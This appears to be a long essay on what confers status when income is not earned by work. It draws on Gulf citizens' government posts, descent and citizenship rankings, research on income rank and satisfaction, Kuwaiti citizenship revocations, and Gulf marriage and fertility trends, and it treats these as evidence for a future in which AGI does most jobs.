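# Status without earned income: evidence from Gulf citizens, hereditary elites, lottery winners and cash payments

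## How work and income came to rank people

In most rich societies, a person's job and its pay are the main public signs of rank. People meeting for the first time ask each other what they do and adjust their manner to the answer. But some groups have lived for years or generations on money that was not pay for work. They include the citizens of the Gulf oil states, the bannermen of Qing China (a hereditary class of soldiers on state stipends), British peers, lottery winners and pensioners. Alaskans receive a yearly dividend from a state oil fund, some American tribes divide their casino profits among their members, and researchers in rich and poor countries have given people cash to see what they do with it.

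Payments of this kind are unearned income, meaning income that is not payment for the recipient's work. Unearned income is an unconditional livelihood when it is enough to live on and a person gets it whether or not they work. Many of these payments fall well short of this, but they are still the closest thing to evidence on what would determine people's status, fill their days and shape their families if artificial general intelligence (AGI) took over most jobs. AGI here means AI able to do nearly all the work that employers now pay people for.

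### Status, wealth and power

Status is the respect and deference a person receives from others, relative to what others receive. The sociologist Max Weber treated it as a distinct form of inequality, and *The Significance of Status* (Ridgeway and Markus, 2022) also separates it from wealth and power. On their account, wealth is the possession of money, goods and other resources that people can exchange. Power comes from control over positions in the organisations that produce and distribute those resources, while status exists only in other people's shared opinion. A moneylender may be rich but despised, and a retired judge may keep the town's respect after losing the powers of the office.

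A government can quickly raise someone's income, but it cannot make the neighbours think more of them. Ridgeway and Markus argue that groups give status based partly on how valuable a member seems to the group, and partly on long-standing beliefs about which kinds of people are worthier or more competent, such as beliefs about race and gender. If a group measures value by paid work, someone who lives on a stipend has less evidence of their value to it. The long-standing beliefs affect that person's status whether or not they have a job.

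People often judge rank by status markers, which are visible signs such as a job title, a surname or a car. In Ridgeway and Markus's example, a BMW ranks above a Kia because people associate the two cars with different kinds of owner. A marker can therefore lose its effect on perceived rank when different kinds of people start using it.

Sociologists also separate ascribed status, which comes with birth or membership, from achieved status, which comes from what a person does. A duke's eldest son has ascribed status and a surgeon has achieved status. Jobs are the main modern source of achieved status, so a society that lost them might fall back on ranking people by birth or membership. Several of the populations above seem to rank people this way, though some were hereditary societies to begin with.

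Psychologists distinguish two ways that people gain rank, dominance and prestige. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019) sets out Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's version of the distinction. Dominance is influence gained through threat or fear, such as fear of violence or of losing access to resources. Prestige is influence that others freely give to someone skilled or knowledgeable, because staying close to that person is a good way to learn. A workplace usually contains both. A boss who can sack people has some dominance, and a colleague whom everyone consults has prestige. An unconditional livelihood would weaken the boss's dominance, because people who lost their jobs could still pay the rent, but it would hardly change the colleague's standing.

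The distinction between dominance and prestige holds up well. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (2026), a review, reports that both are effective routes to status, and that researchers have distinguished them in North America and in small traditional communities around the world. According to *Rebels with a cause?*, people tend to dislike dominant individuals and seldom grant them influence by choice, but warm to them during economic uncertainty or conflict between groups. The evidence is weaker for the supposed link between prestige and competence. The 2019 study found both kinds of hierarchy in real groups, but neither was related to what members knew about the task.

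Removing coercion would probably not flatten these hierarchies. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) combines a computer model of group decisions with an experiment that measured how strongly prestige influences people. In the model, prestige alone produced groups ranging from egalitarian to autocratic, depending on the strength of its influence. At the strength measured in the experiment, a few individuals led the group's decisions. This result comes from a simulation that no society has tested, but it gives little reason to hope that people with secure incomes would stop ranking each other.

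### Leisure and spending as proof of rank

Work has not always raised a person's standing. Bellezza (2024), in *How Busyness Became the New Status Symbol*, recalls that free men in ancient Greece held work in contempt and that wealthy Romans prized *otium*, freedom from it. The American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen set out the classic theory of leisure as a sign of status in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that wealth brings esteem only if other people can see it. An idle life is one way to show it, since only somebody with other means can afford to earn nothing. Veblen called this conspicuous leisure, and he described labour as "a mark of poverty and subjection". Because leisure leaves little visible evidence, the leisured acquire accomplishments that take years and earn nothing. A gentleman's Latin and Greek were evidence of leisure because a labourer had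 no years to spare for learning them.

Conspicuous consumption is spending meant to show others the spender's wealth or rank. One of Veblen's examples was the hand-wrought silver spoon, which works no better than a machine-made one but costs many times as much. The spoon is evidence of wealth because a poor household could not afford the waste. Veblen expected people in cities to rely more on spending and less on leisure to show rank, because strangers can see a coat or a carriage but cannot know how its owner spends the day.

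The economist Fred Hirsch described a limit on this kind of competition in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). People value positional goods for their rank among similar goods, so not everyone can have more of them. If every income in a town doubles, the town still has only one house with the best view over the bay, and its price rises. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. Equal payments to everyone, however large, cannot give a whole population more positional goods.

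Hirsch also expected relative position to matter more as countries grew rich and material needs became less pressing. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025), a comparison across countries, provides evidence against this. It finds that life satisfaction depends less on relative income, and more on absolute income, in rich countries than in poor ones. Relative income also mattered less where people were more individualistic and more trusting, and more where incomes were more unequal. Positional goods still exist, but how much people care about their position seems to depend on the society.

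### Busyness in America, leisure in Italy

The idle gentleman Veblen described would impress fewer Americans today. According to research Bellezza cites, working hours in the United States fell for a century, then began to rise around 1970, particularly among highly educated, well-paid men. In experiments published in 2017, Bellezza and fellow marketing scholars Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan had already studied what people infer from others' long working hours.

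In one experiment, participants read a short description of a fictional 35-year-old named Jeff and rated his social status. Some read that he worked long hours and had a full calendar, others that he did not work and led a leisurely life. American participants rated his status higher when he was busy, while Italian participants rated it higher when he led a leisurely life. In another experiment, participants looked at a fictional friend's Facebook posts and rated the friend's status higher when the posts were about overwork.

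The researchers attributed the American result to an inference that busy people are competent and ambitious, and therefore scarce and in demand. Busy people thus display their own scarcity rather than the scarce goods that Veblen's rich displayed. Bellezza connects this with knowledge economies, in which firms compete for talent. Long hours on a farm or in a factory may have looked virtuous, but they did not suggest that employers were competing for the worker. People also admire long hours more if they believe that hard work leads to success and that people can rise in society. These beliefs are generally stronger in the United States than in continental Europe.

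*Conspicuous Consumption of Time* (Holthoff and Scheiben, 2019) repeated the work in Germany and found that busyness raised perceived status there too, so the contrast is not simply between America and Europe. It also looked at particular pastimes shown on Facebook, and found that travel, cultural events and dining out brought even higher status than busyness at work. The status people attach to leisure therefore depends a good deal on which leisure they have in mind. A man of 35 who does not work might be an heir or might be unemployed, and Americans and Italians may guess differently. These ratings also measure guesses about someone's position rather than respect for them. Even so, the same fact about a person raised their apparent rank in one rich country and lowered it in another, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed link between work and standing.

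### Income as a rank

Pay sorts people more finely than job titles do, and one line of research holds that the sorting is most of what pay does for satisfaction. Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness* (2010), used seven years of the British Household Panel Survey, which questions the same households year after year. Some 12,000 adults had rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. For each person the researchers computed

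R = (i − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of people in the comparison group and i − 1 is the number with lower incomes, so that the poorest person scores 0 and the richest 1. With age, education, employment, marriage and other circumstances held constant, the top of the order was 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the bottom. Income itself (in logarithms) also predicted satisfaction when it stood alone in the equation. With both measures in, rank kept its whole effect, at 0.30, and income had none, at −0.006. The pattern was similar when the researchers ranked people only against others of the same region, the same age, or the same sex and education. People higher up the order counted about one and three-quarter times as much as people lower down.

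If that is right, raising everyone's income raises nobody's satisfaction, because people cannot all move up in rank. The statistical margin was small, though. The equation with rank accounted for 8.38 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction, and the equation with income for 8.26 per cent. Within a single country, income and income rank are nearly the same variable, so small choices of method can change which one fits better.

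FitzRoy and Nolan (2021), in *Income Status and Life Satisfaction*, ran into this problem with the same British survey, extended to 2017. Rank mattered in their results, but so did household income and the average income of the comparison group. When they grouped people by age alone and left out the controls for health, which was closer to what Boyce and colleagues had done, household income appeared to lose its significance again. They also point out that if only rank mattered, extra money would not make the poorest households more satisfied as long as the income order stayed the same. They call this implausible, which seems right.

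FitzRoy and Nolan's findings on retirement bear directly on life without a job. Among people aged 45 and over who had not retired, higher rank was associated with higher satisfaction, while among retired people the estimated link was practically zero. That estimate is imprecise, and retired people were still less satisfied when their comparison group was richer, so people do not seem to stop comparing themselves with others when they retire.

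The widest test is *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026), which used Gallup polls of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Income and rank are hard to separate within a country, where their correlation averaged 0.97. Pooling the countries lowered it to 0.50, because an income that is middling in a rich country would be near the top in a poor one. Moving from the bottom to the top of the national income ranking was associated with about one extra point on a life-evaluation scale from 0 to 10, and absolute income added nothing significant. How much more the richer people earned also made little difference. In 79 of 88 countries, a measure based only on the number of people above and below fitted best. An earlier study, *Inequality and Social Rank* (2020), had found that extra income adds more to satisfaction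 in more equal countries. The rank hypothesis predicts this, because a small raise moves a person above many others when incomes are close together.

The effect was about 80 per cent smaller in the countries with the most civic engagement (volunteering and helping others, for example) than in those with the least, and about three times as large in the most materialistic countries as in the least. Perhaps income matters less to people where they have other ways to earn respect. These are correlations, however, and two of the paper's own checks did not support its main result. Absolute income became significant when the researchers left out national characteristics such as health spending, and income rank was no longer significant when they adjusted household income for household size. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest this is because people compare the incomes they can see, which are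 unadjusted. That may be so, but Boyce and colleagues had adjusted for household size and still found the rank effect.

*Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* (Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Finland in which about 6,600 people aged 35 to 45 guessed their place in several income rankings. The researchers then told randomly chosen participants their true place among people of the same age, education, occupation or municipality, or in the whole country, and told a control group nothing. Nine in ten had placed themselves too low in the national ranking. Participants who learned that they ranked higher than they had thought became more satisfied with their incomes. The increase was about 0.11 standard deviations for someone who had underestimated their rank among people of the same age by ten percentage points. Effects on life satisfaction were smaller and mostly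 insignificant, and information about national rank had little effect on either kind of satisfaction.

The Finnish experiment changed what people knew about their rank without changing the rank itself, so actually rising in rank might have a larger effect. The experiment does suggest that people compare themselves mainly with those close to them. When participants could choose which ranking to see, they most often chose the one for their own occupation, a comparison group that would disappear along with the jobs.

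On this evidence, income rank probably matters in addition to income itself, and more in some places than in others. It probably affects how people feel about their money more than how they feel about their lives.

### Comparing the cases

Unearned income can change a person's rank or leave it unchanged. A lottery winner becomes richer than the neighbours, but an equal dividend to every Alaskan preserves the order of incomes. This makes the cases useful, but none of them is a clean test of what happens when a living stops depending on work. Such a test, which nobody has run, would randomly choose some of many similar societies and give everyone in them a permanent livelihood while something other than people did the work. Gulf citizens got oil money, a large foreign workforce and new cities within a few decades. Pensioners grow old at the same time as they stop working. British peers inherited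 titles and political power along with their land, so the effect of their income can't be isolated. Lottery winners come nearest to being randomly chosen, but each of them lives among people who still have jobs.

The cases differ in the size of the payment, whether it is permanent, whether everyone in the community receives it, whether paid work remains open to recipients, and who does the work instead. A payment that only covers a holiday cannot show whether people would give up their jobs, and people promised cash for three years have good reason to keep theirs. If everyone in a community receives the money, receiving it does not distinguish anyone from their neighbours. If paid work remains open, recipients can still gain rank through a career, as many do.

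People who live off the work of foreign labourers, tenants or servants can rank themselves above those workers, but it is not clear that living off the work of machines would give them anyone to rank above.

| Case | Size | Permanence | Who receives it | Is paid work open? | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf citizens | Large, much of it as government salaries and services | While oil and gas revenue lasts | Citizens, but not foreign residents | Yes, chiefly in government | Mostly foreign workers |
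| Qing bannermen | A living at first, less later | Hereditary | Banner households, through soldiers' posts | Largely closed outside soldiering and office | Chinese commoners |
| British peers | Often very large | Hereditary, with the estate | A few hundred families | Open in law, discouraged by custom | Tenants and servants |
| Lottery winners | From trivial to enormous | One prize, sometimes in instalments | The winner | Yes | Everyone else |
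| Alaskans | Small | Yearly, in varying amounts | Nearly all residents | Yes | Mostly the recipients |
| Tribes with casino payments | From small to more than a living | While profits last | Enrolled members | Yes | Members and outsiders |
| Cash trials | Usually less than a living | Mostly months or a few years | Chosen individuals or whole villages | Yes | Recipients and their neighbours |
| Pensioners | Often a living | For life | Most people above a certain age | To some | Younger people |

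Three questions apply to each case. The first is what ranks people when pay does not, such as lineage, a government post or spending. The second is what gives their days a purpose, since a job supplies a timetable and company as well as money. The third is what happens to marriage and births. Money can help a couple set up house, but it can also raise the price of a good match for everybody, a form of competition that economists have modelled formally. A rise in births after a payment may mean only that people are having children sooner, without any change in completed fertility, the number they have over a lifetime.

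## Gulf citizens: government posts, lineage and citizenship as ranks

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are rentier states, which get most of their income from abroad, in this case from oil and gas, and distribute it to citizens instead of taxing them. Two or three generations of citizens have lived on this money while foreigners did most of the work. Citizens still rank one another, but pay from an ordinary job affects their status less than descent, a government post, closeness to the ruling family and citizenship itself.

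### How the money reaches citizens

A Qatari can expect free schooling, healthcare, water and electricity, and pays no income tax. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) also lists benefits that citizens have to apply for, including government jobs, plots of land and marriage allowances. Kuwaitis and Emiratis have similar entitlements. Because Gulf laws long required most foreign owners to have a local partner or sponsor, some citizens also receive a fee or a share of the profits for lending their names to foreigners' businesses, without doing any of the work. *Reforms or deforms* (2025), a study of labour reform in the UAE, calls this "Arbab entrepreneurship", from a word for boss, and reports that Emiratis are anxious about it ending.

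Qatar's revenue from oil and gas exports in 2018 was more than $175,000 for each of its roughly 350,000 citizens, according to Gengler and colleagues. Citizens received much less than that. The state invests some of the revenue abroad and spends some on the military, and the ruling family may still receive close to a third, its share under British administration.

Public salaries and subsidies made up 71 per cent of Kuwait's 2020–21 budget, according to Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models*. The article puts this at $75 billion, but that was about the size of the whole budget, so the true figure was probably nearer $53 billion. That is roughly $35,000 a year for each of Kuwait's 1.5 million citizens, including children. This overstates what citizens receive, because some of the money goes to foreign residents. An average for the UAE would be less informative, because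 Abu Dhabi has most of the oil and some of the other emirates are much poorer.

Much of the money Kuwait's government gives citizens is salaries, which only people with a government post receive. A Kuwaiti who never takes a post still gets free schooling and cheap electricity, but has to find the rest of a living elsewhere. Gulf citizens' livelihoods are therefore not fully unconditional, though they come close if the post demands little and the government almost never sacks anyone. Women have weaker claims on the state than men. Noria Research points out that loans for marriage and housing go to men as heads of household, and that Kuwaiti women cannot pass their citizenship to a husband or child.

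Few Gulf citizens work outside government. The employment tables in the Gulf Research Center's *GCC* (Gulf Cooperation Council) show 73,741 Kuwaitis in private-sector jobs at the end of 2024, or 4.2 per cent of all private-sector workers. In Qatar the figure for 2023 was 10,724, or 0.6 per cent. These workers make up about one in twenty Kuwaiti citizens and one in thirty Qataris, counting children and the old. The UAE does not publish comparable numbers, but an older column in The National, *Be realistic about UAE employment*, put the share of working Emiratis employed by the government at 90 per cent. In Saudi Arabia, where oil money has to support many more people, citizens hold a fifth of private-sector jobs.

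### Descent

Before oil, a tribe on the Arabian Peninsula was an economic and military organisation. Its members herded animals, raided settlements and protected caravans. Hertog's *The Political Decline and Social Rise of Tribal Identity in the GCC* (2018) describes how states with oil money took over these functions or ended them. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman now pay tribal leaders, and the Saudi interior ministry decides who counts as a sheikh.

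Tribal descent still matters socially, above all in marriage. Relatives of young Saudi couples have gone to court to have marriages dissolved, arguing that the spouses' tribes were incompatible. Judges granted several of these requests until the Supreme Judicial Council told them to stop. Families might consider a couple too far apart in rank to marry even if the two had similar incomes, degrees and government jobs.

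In *Of Sand or Soil*, Samin (2016) studied Saudis who were unsure of their place in this order. Many hundreds of them wrote to Hamad al-Jasir, a scholar who published tribal genealogies, hoping he would confirm their descent from a tribe. Most were of nontribal or lower-status origin. They were working to acquire a status that is, in principle, ascribed by descent.

According to a review of the book in Jadaliyya (2016), written proof of descent became so valuable partly because the government began in 1969 to require a four-part name on identity cards: a person's own name, the father's, the grandfather's and the tribe's. If people could not credibly link themselves to a prominent tribe, this shortcoming was now visible on their papers. The rapid changes after the oil boom of 1973 added to their uncertainty. Town and tribal elders had once settled claims of descent by word of mouth, but now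 people looked to printed books. The contest over these books became so disruptive that the interior ministry took control of genealogy in the 1990s.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from oil income. Tribal names on identity cards might have raised the value of descent in a poor country too, and Saudis depend less on the state for a living than Kuwaitis or Qataris do. The review argues that Samin overstates the importance of genealogy in Saudi politics and society. But the letters to al-Jasir show that people kept caring about descent despite an oil boom and a modern bureaucracy, and the bureaucracy probably made them care more.

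### Posts and connections

Citizens do not share the oil money equally. Gengler and colleagues describe a pyramid with the ruling family at the top, which manages the state's investments and brokers its trade deals. Merchant, tribal and religious families whose support the rulers need come next, and they get the better posts, contracts and land. Most citizens depend on junior government jobs and services open to everyone. Household incomes also vary more among citizens of the three richest Gulf states than among those of Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia. A comparison of only six countries is weak evidence about causes, but it gives no sign that more oil money makes citizens more equal.

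A junior government post does little to raise a Qatari above other Qataris, because most can get one. Senior posts require some mix of skill and connections, and political appointments and licences to import goods have stricter conditions still. Qataris have to appeal directly to the royal court for a plot of land, and many are disappointed. Closeness to the rulers is worth money, and a good post or plot is a visible sign of it.

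Gengler and colleagues tested how citizens value these benefits in a telephone survey of 812 Qataris in early 2016, when the oil price had fallen to about $27 a barrel. Interviewers asked people to imagine that the state had to cut spending, then read out two pairs of benefits and asked which pair they would keep. For example, a person might choose between free electricity plus government job opportunities and free healthcare plus no taxes. Each person made three choices. A computer paired the benefits at random, so the researchers could calculate how much each benefit raised or lowered a pair's chance of being chosen.

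| Benefit | Change in the chance that people kept the pair (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free education | +13 |
| Free healthcare | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government job opportunities | +4 |
| Land allotment | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

The result for government jobs was marginally significant. A second experiment in the same survey covered areas of state spending. Health raised a pair's chance of selection by 18 points and education raised it by 17. Foreign investment lowered it by 10, and involvement in regional crises, such as Qatar's intervention in Libya, lowered it by 24.

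The researchers conclude that most citizens prefer benefits that reach everybody to more lucrative ones that depend on connections. This fits the low scores for land and allowances, but not the score for freedom from taxes, which every citizen enjoys. Gengler and colleagues suggest that people may mind losing a benefit more than paying a new cost, or that Qataris have too little experience of taxes to judge what they would pay. Schools and hospitals may also matter more to people than a plot of land. Although the survey asked Qataris what they wanted to keep, not whom they respect, its results fit a society in which ordinary citizens know that personal favours go mainly to other people.

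### Citizens, foreigners and the people in between

The widest gap in the Gulf is between citizens and everyone else. About 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). In the UAE the share is about 11.5 per cent, according to CSIS's *Manufacturing New Loyalties in the UAE*. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a foreign worker's right to stay depends on an employer. Recent reforms have loosened the system, but the Migration Policy Institute finds that foreign investors and white-collar workers have gained most.

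In *Political Naturalisation*, Al Hussein (2026) describes Emirati national identity as centred on material and legal privileges that only Emiratis receive. *Possible Citizens* draws on interviews with applicants for Emirati citizenship, many of whom had lived with uncertain status for a long time. They did not side with newer migrants, although both groups had experienced exclusion. An applicant whose case is undecided has reason to keep a distance from people of lower status.

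Kuwait also ranks its citizens against each other. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* traces the division to the Nationality Law of 1959, which reserved citizenship "by origin" for people who had settled in Kuwait before 1920 and stayed. Others could become citizens only through naturalisation. Townspeople could prove residence with birth certificates and property papers, which Bedouin herders rarely had. Many people received no nationality. Kuwaitis call them Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without".

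Luck could decide which class a family ended up in. A Kuwaiti told the magazine about a stateless shepherd who took three sheep to the house of a man on the naturalisation committee. The official found the completed file of an applicant nobody could locate, and let the shepherd put his own photograph on it. The shepherd became a Kuwaiti by origin, with a new name and a new tribe.

After the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91, Kuwait reclassified the children of naturalised citizens as citizens by origin. It has now reversed this, so the descendants of naturalised citizens will always count as naturalised. Only citizens by origin can vote or stand for parliament. These rights have little practical use at present, because the emir dissolved parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution, but they still mark who ranks as fully Kuwaiti.

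The government has also been revoking people's citizenship since March 2024. In August 2025 the interior minister put the number of cases at close to 50,000. By 15 April 2026 the Newsroom Initiative, an independent monitor, had counted 71,059 in the official gazette, equal to 4.6 per cent of the citizen population. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that the total might be 250,000 to 300,000, nearly one citizen in five, if wives, children and grandchildren were included.

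Most of the people who lost their Kuwaiti citizenship had acquired it legally, according to New Lines Magazine, although the government says it is removing forgers and people with a second nationality. They include 31,703 women who had given up another nationality when they married Kuwaitis, and who lost their citizenship within two months in the winter of 2024–25. A 60-year-old widow, born and raised in Kuwait, took her documents to a government office to prove she was Kuwaiti. A policeman sent her to a separate hall, where another woman had wrapped herself from head to toe in the national flag.

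Kuwaitis who lose their citizenship can also lose their passports, state services and government jobs, according to *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) by ADHRB, a human rights group that campaigns on the Gulf. A decree in April 2026 left them very little scope to challenge the decision in court, and in July the government ended naturalisation. A further 415 people lost their citizenship in October, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). In December, Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported more revocations.

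Observers disagree about the motive. Noria Research argues that having fewer citizens makes the oil money last longer. Some Kuwaitis told New Lines Magazine that the real target was parliament, where Bedouin members had led the opposition. The emir has prayed for a Kuwait "clean and free of the impurities that have clung to it". These explanations are compatible. When membership brings both an income and a rank, existing members have two reasons to keep others out. American tribes that share casino profits have had disputes over membership too. Haidar's case also shows that wealth and citizenship can be separate ranks, since a billionaire may not count as Kuwaiti.

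### Number plates, falcons and camels

Wealthy people in the Gulf also compete through conspicuous consumption, and car number plates are a clear example. In 2008 a bidder in Abu Dhabi paid 52.2 million dirhams (about $14 million) for a plate with the single digit 1. In 2023 the Dubai plate P 7 sold for 55 million dirhams (about $15 million) at a charity auction. Like Veblen's silver spoon, such a plate works no better than an ordinary one. It is also a positional good, because each series has only one number 1, however many plates the authorities issue.

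Foreigners can also bid. An Indian businessman living in Dubai paid 33 million dirhams for the plate D 5 in 2016. A low number is therefore good evidence that the driver is rich, but it does not show that the driver is a citizen or comes from an old family.

Falcons and camels are more closely connected with descent, because they recall desert life before oil. At a Saudi auction in 2021, one falcon sold for 1.75 million riyals (about $467,000). That year the King Abdulaziz Camel Festival near Riyadh, which includes a camel beauty contest, offered about $66 million in prizes, and its organisers disqualified more than 40 camels for Botox injections and other cosmetic treatments. The scholar Madawi Al-Rasheed observes that camel pageants and falconry in the UAE have become commercial spectacles. But Hertog mentions an official ban on tribal slurs at the Saudi National Camel Festival, which suggests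 that some owners and spectators still treat it as a contest between tribes.

Only the very rich pay prices like these, so the prices are poor evidence about most citizens. Lavish weddings are another form of display, and many more families hold them.

### Patriots who want a government job

Gulf rulers have been trying to persuade citizens to want something other than a state salary. Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, the Emirati foreign minister, told 3,000 students that they "need to stop thinking of a government job", according to The National's *Contributing is also an act of giving*. Emirati schools also taught that hard work, initiative and starting a business were ways to serve the nation.

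The political scientist Calvert Jones concludes in *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017) that the campaign increased patriotism but discouraged the enterprising attitudes it was supposed to produce. *Innovators…for the Nation?*, a conference abstract on the Emirati school reform, describes a survey of 2,001 young people in 2011 and 2012. The reform had reached only some types of school, and the survey covered older and younger year groups in both reformed and unreformed schools. The analysis took the difference between year groups in the reformed schools and subtracted the same difference in the unreformed ones. This removes any lasting contrast between the two kinds of school, such as richer parents at one of them, but it gives the effect of the reform only if the two differences would have been equal without it.

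Students in the reformed schools were more nationalistic, as the rulers had hoped, but they were much more likely to say that citizens had a right to a government job, and less inclined to start a business. Jones calls such young people "entitled patriots", a phrase she discusses in CSIS's *National Service and the "Entitled Patriot"*. In her review of the book, Al-Rasheed adds that civic pride and interest in voluntary work rose too, but willingness to work hard and take risks apparently did not.

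One plausible explanation is that the lessons taught students they were valuable because they were Emirati. A government job would then seem less like a reward for effort than something the country owed its citizens. However, the survey recorded what students said at school, and many may have changed their minds once they were looking for work. Patriotism can also encourage study. According to CSIS, young people in Ras al-Khaimah, one of the poorer emirates, planned to serve the nation by studying subjects such as law and space science, and regarded their studies as their main patriotic duty.

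### How Kuwaitis spend their days

There is much less evidence on how citizens fill their time. *Kuwait* (2026), an essay by Bryn Barnard for the Institute of Current World Affairs, presents the country as a preview of a world without work. It offers one teacher's observations: Barnard is an artist who taught for five years at an international school in Kuwait. Barnard writes that most government jobs exist to pass money to citizens, that employees are almost never dismissed and that absenteeism is chronic. One investigation found an employee who had drawn a salary for more than ten years without turning up.

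Barnard's students were among the most creative he has taught, but some could not tie their shoes or pack their own bags because maids had always done it for them. Paid foreign tutors wrote their homework, and migrant craftsmen at a Kuwait City market built their school models. Adults spent their free time at malls, restaurants, desert farms and seaside chalets, or racing cars and riding jet skis. Men also met every week at a *diwaniya*, and women at an *istiqbal*, to eat, gossip, arrange marriages and discuss politics. These gatherings supply some of the company and routine that other people get from a job.

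The children at an international school are unlikely to be typical, and we can't infer from one absent official how many others stay away. Barnard concludes that people in Kuwait are fairly content because the country came 30th in the 2025 World Happiness Report. But that ranking is based on how residents, including foreigners, rate their lives as a whole. It doesn't measure whether Kuwaiti officials are satisfied with jobs that require little work, which would be much better evidence about purpose.

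Barnard also describes exceptions among Kuwaitis. The country has a thriving television industry, and the sculptor Sami Mohamed and the painter Shurooq Amin are well known abroad. Fahed Al-Habib went to San Francisco on a government scholarship, stayed in the United States and worked his way up from editorial assistant to visual effects producer at Marvel Studios. Such people have prestige in the psychologists' sense, because others admire their skill, and some of them used state money to develop that skill.

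There are other reasons to doubt the stereotype of the idle Gulf citizen. According to Noria Research, average earnings in Oman are 97 per cent higher in the public sector than in the private sector, so people who prefer government jobs may be no lazier than anyone else. The state has often been women's main route into paid work, and in Bahrain women hold 56 per cent of government jobs. Comfort has not made everyone passive, either. Gengler and colleagues cite interviews with more than 100 Gulf citizens active in opposition politics, and Al-Rasheed criticises Jones for overlooking around a hundred educated Emiratis whom the authorities had detained since 2011 for demanding political rights.

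In *The Gulf Moment and the Making of the Khaleeji State* (2024; *Khaleeji* means "of the Gulf"), Abdulla goes further and argues that scholars should drop the idea of the rentier state. Abdulla contends that good government and a diversifying economy, led by the UAE, now drive the region more than oil does. That may be true of the UAE's businesses and airports, but it is harder to reconcile with how very few Qataris work in the private sector.

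### Citizens without a post

There are no longer enough government jobs for the young people who want one. Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, argues that tight budgets and growing populations have produced a new class of outsiders, citizens who cannot get a state job and have to compete with low-paid migrants for work in private firms. Pressure to find private jobs for citizens is greatest in Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Oman, according to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf. Gengler and colleagues quote a 20-year-old Saudi working at McDonald's who said that the older generation could go straight from university into government.

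Even in the UAE, one of the richer Gulf states, Emiratis in *Reforms or deforms* said that the government was pushing them out of secure public posts into precarious private ones. They felt that it now did more for foreigners, and some feared that citizens and foreigners would change places. An advertisement inviting citizens to work at the sandwich chain Subway caused a national scandal there, the German broadcaster DW recalled in 2025. Foreigners do this work in Dubai, and many Emiratis evidently thought it beneath a citizen. Paid work can lower a person's rank when it is associated with a lower-ranking group.

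Having a government post probably affects a citizen's rank more now than when almost any citizen could get one. The shortage of posts may also be weakening the distinction between citizens and foreigners. Hertog finds that labour organisations representing citizens without them have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers, who face the same employers and the same low pay.

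## Marriage costs and falling birth rates among Gulf citizens

Gulf governments help citizens with marriage grants, land and housing loans, and several ask for more births. Citizens still marry later than their parents did and have fewer children. Young men blame this on the cost of getting married, much of which goes toward display. If they are right, competition for status is delaying families even among people with fairly secure livelihoods. But birth rates have also fallen in many countries without the Gulf's wedding customs.

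### Marriages, divorces and births

The table covers only citizens because most residents are foreigners, which makes figures for all residents misleading. Women living in the UAE had about 1.46 children each in 2024, according to Gulf House, which publishes analysis of the region. Emirati women had about twice as many.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Qatari women's age at first marriage | 19.2 (1986) | 24.9 (2021) |
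| Qatari men's age at first marriage | 26.3 (2015) | 27.4 (2021) |
| Emirati women's age at marriage | 26.3 (2018) | 28.8 (2022) |
| Emirati men's age at marriage | 30.5 (2018) | 32.6 (2022) |
| Divorces per 1,000 Qatari women aged 15 and over | 7.9 (2015) | 11.0 (2021) |
| Divorces per 1,000 Qatari men aged 15 and over | 9.4 (2015) | 13.0 (2021) |
| Children per Qatari woman | 5.8 (mid-1980s) | 2.5 (2020) |
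| Children per Emirati woman | 3.7 (2016) | 2.9 (2023) |

Most of the Qatari marriage and divorce figures come from *الزواج والطلاق في دولة قطر ٢٠٢١* (2022), an official report by the Planning and Statistics Authority. The marriage age for 1986 is from Akhtar, in *Contemporary Issues in Marriage Law and Practice in Qatar*, and the birth figures are from De Bel Air (2023). The latest Emirati figures come from a parliamentary report described in Gulf News' *UAE citizen birth rate drops 13.5%*. The 2016 figure is from *UAE*, a table by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf populations. The Emirati marriage age rose by more than two years between 2018 and 2022, which is remarkably fast. The pandemic may explain part of the increase.

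The numbers of children per woman are total fertility rates, meaning the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had them at the rate women of that age do now. Total fertility rates fall when women postpone births. Gulf women are marrying later, so the number of children they have over their lifetimes has probably fallen by less than the table suggests.

In Kuwait, 10,564 Kuwaiti couples married in 2024 and about 5,100 divorced, according to Arab Times' *More Love, More Loss?* (2025). The divorces ended marriages from many different years, so these figures don't mean that half of new marriages will fail. More than half of the country's divorces were also revocable, meaning that the husband can cancel the divorce by returning to his wife within a waiting period. Even so, 7.5 per cent of Kuwaitis aged 15 and over were divorced at the last census. That was the highest share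 among the five Gulf states with census figures in *واقع الزواج والطلاق في دول مجلس التعاون لدول الخليج العربية*, a report by GCC-Stat, the Gulf states' joint statistics centre. The figures leave out the UAE. Across the five countries, the share rose from 2.3 to 3.8 per cent in about ten years.

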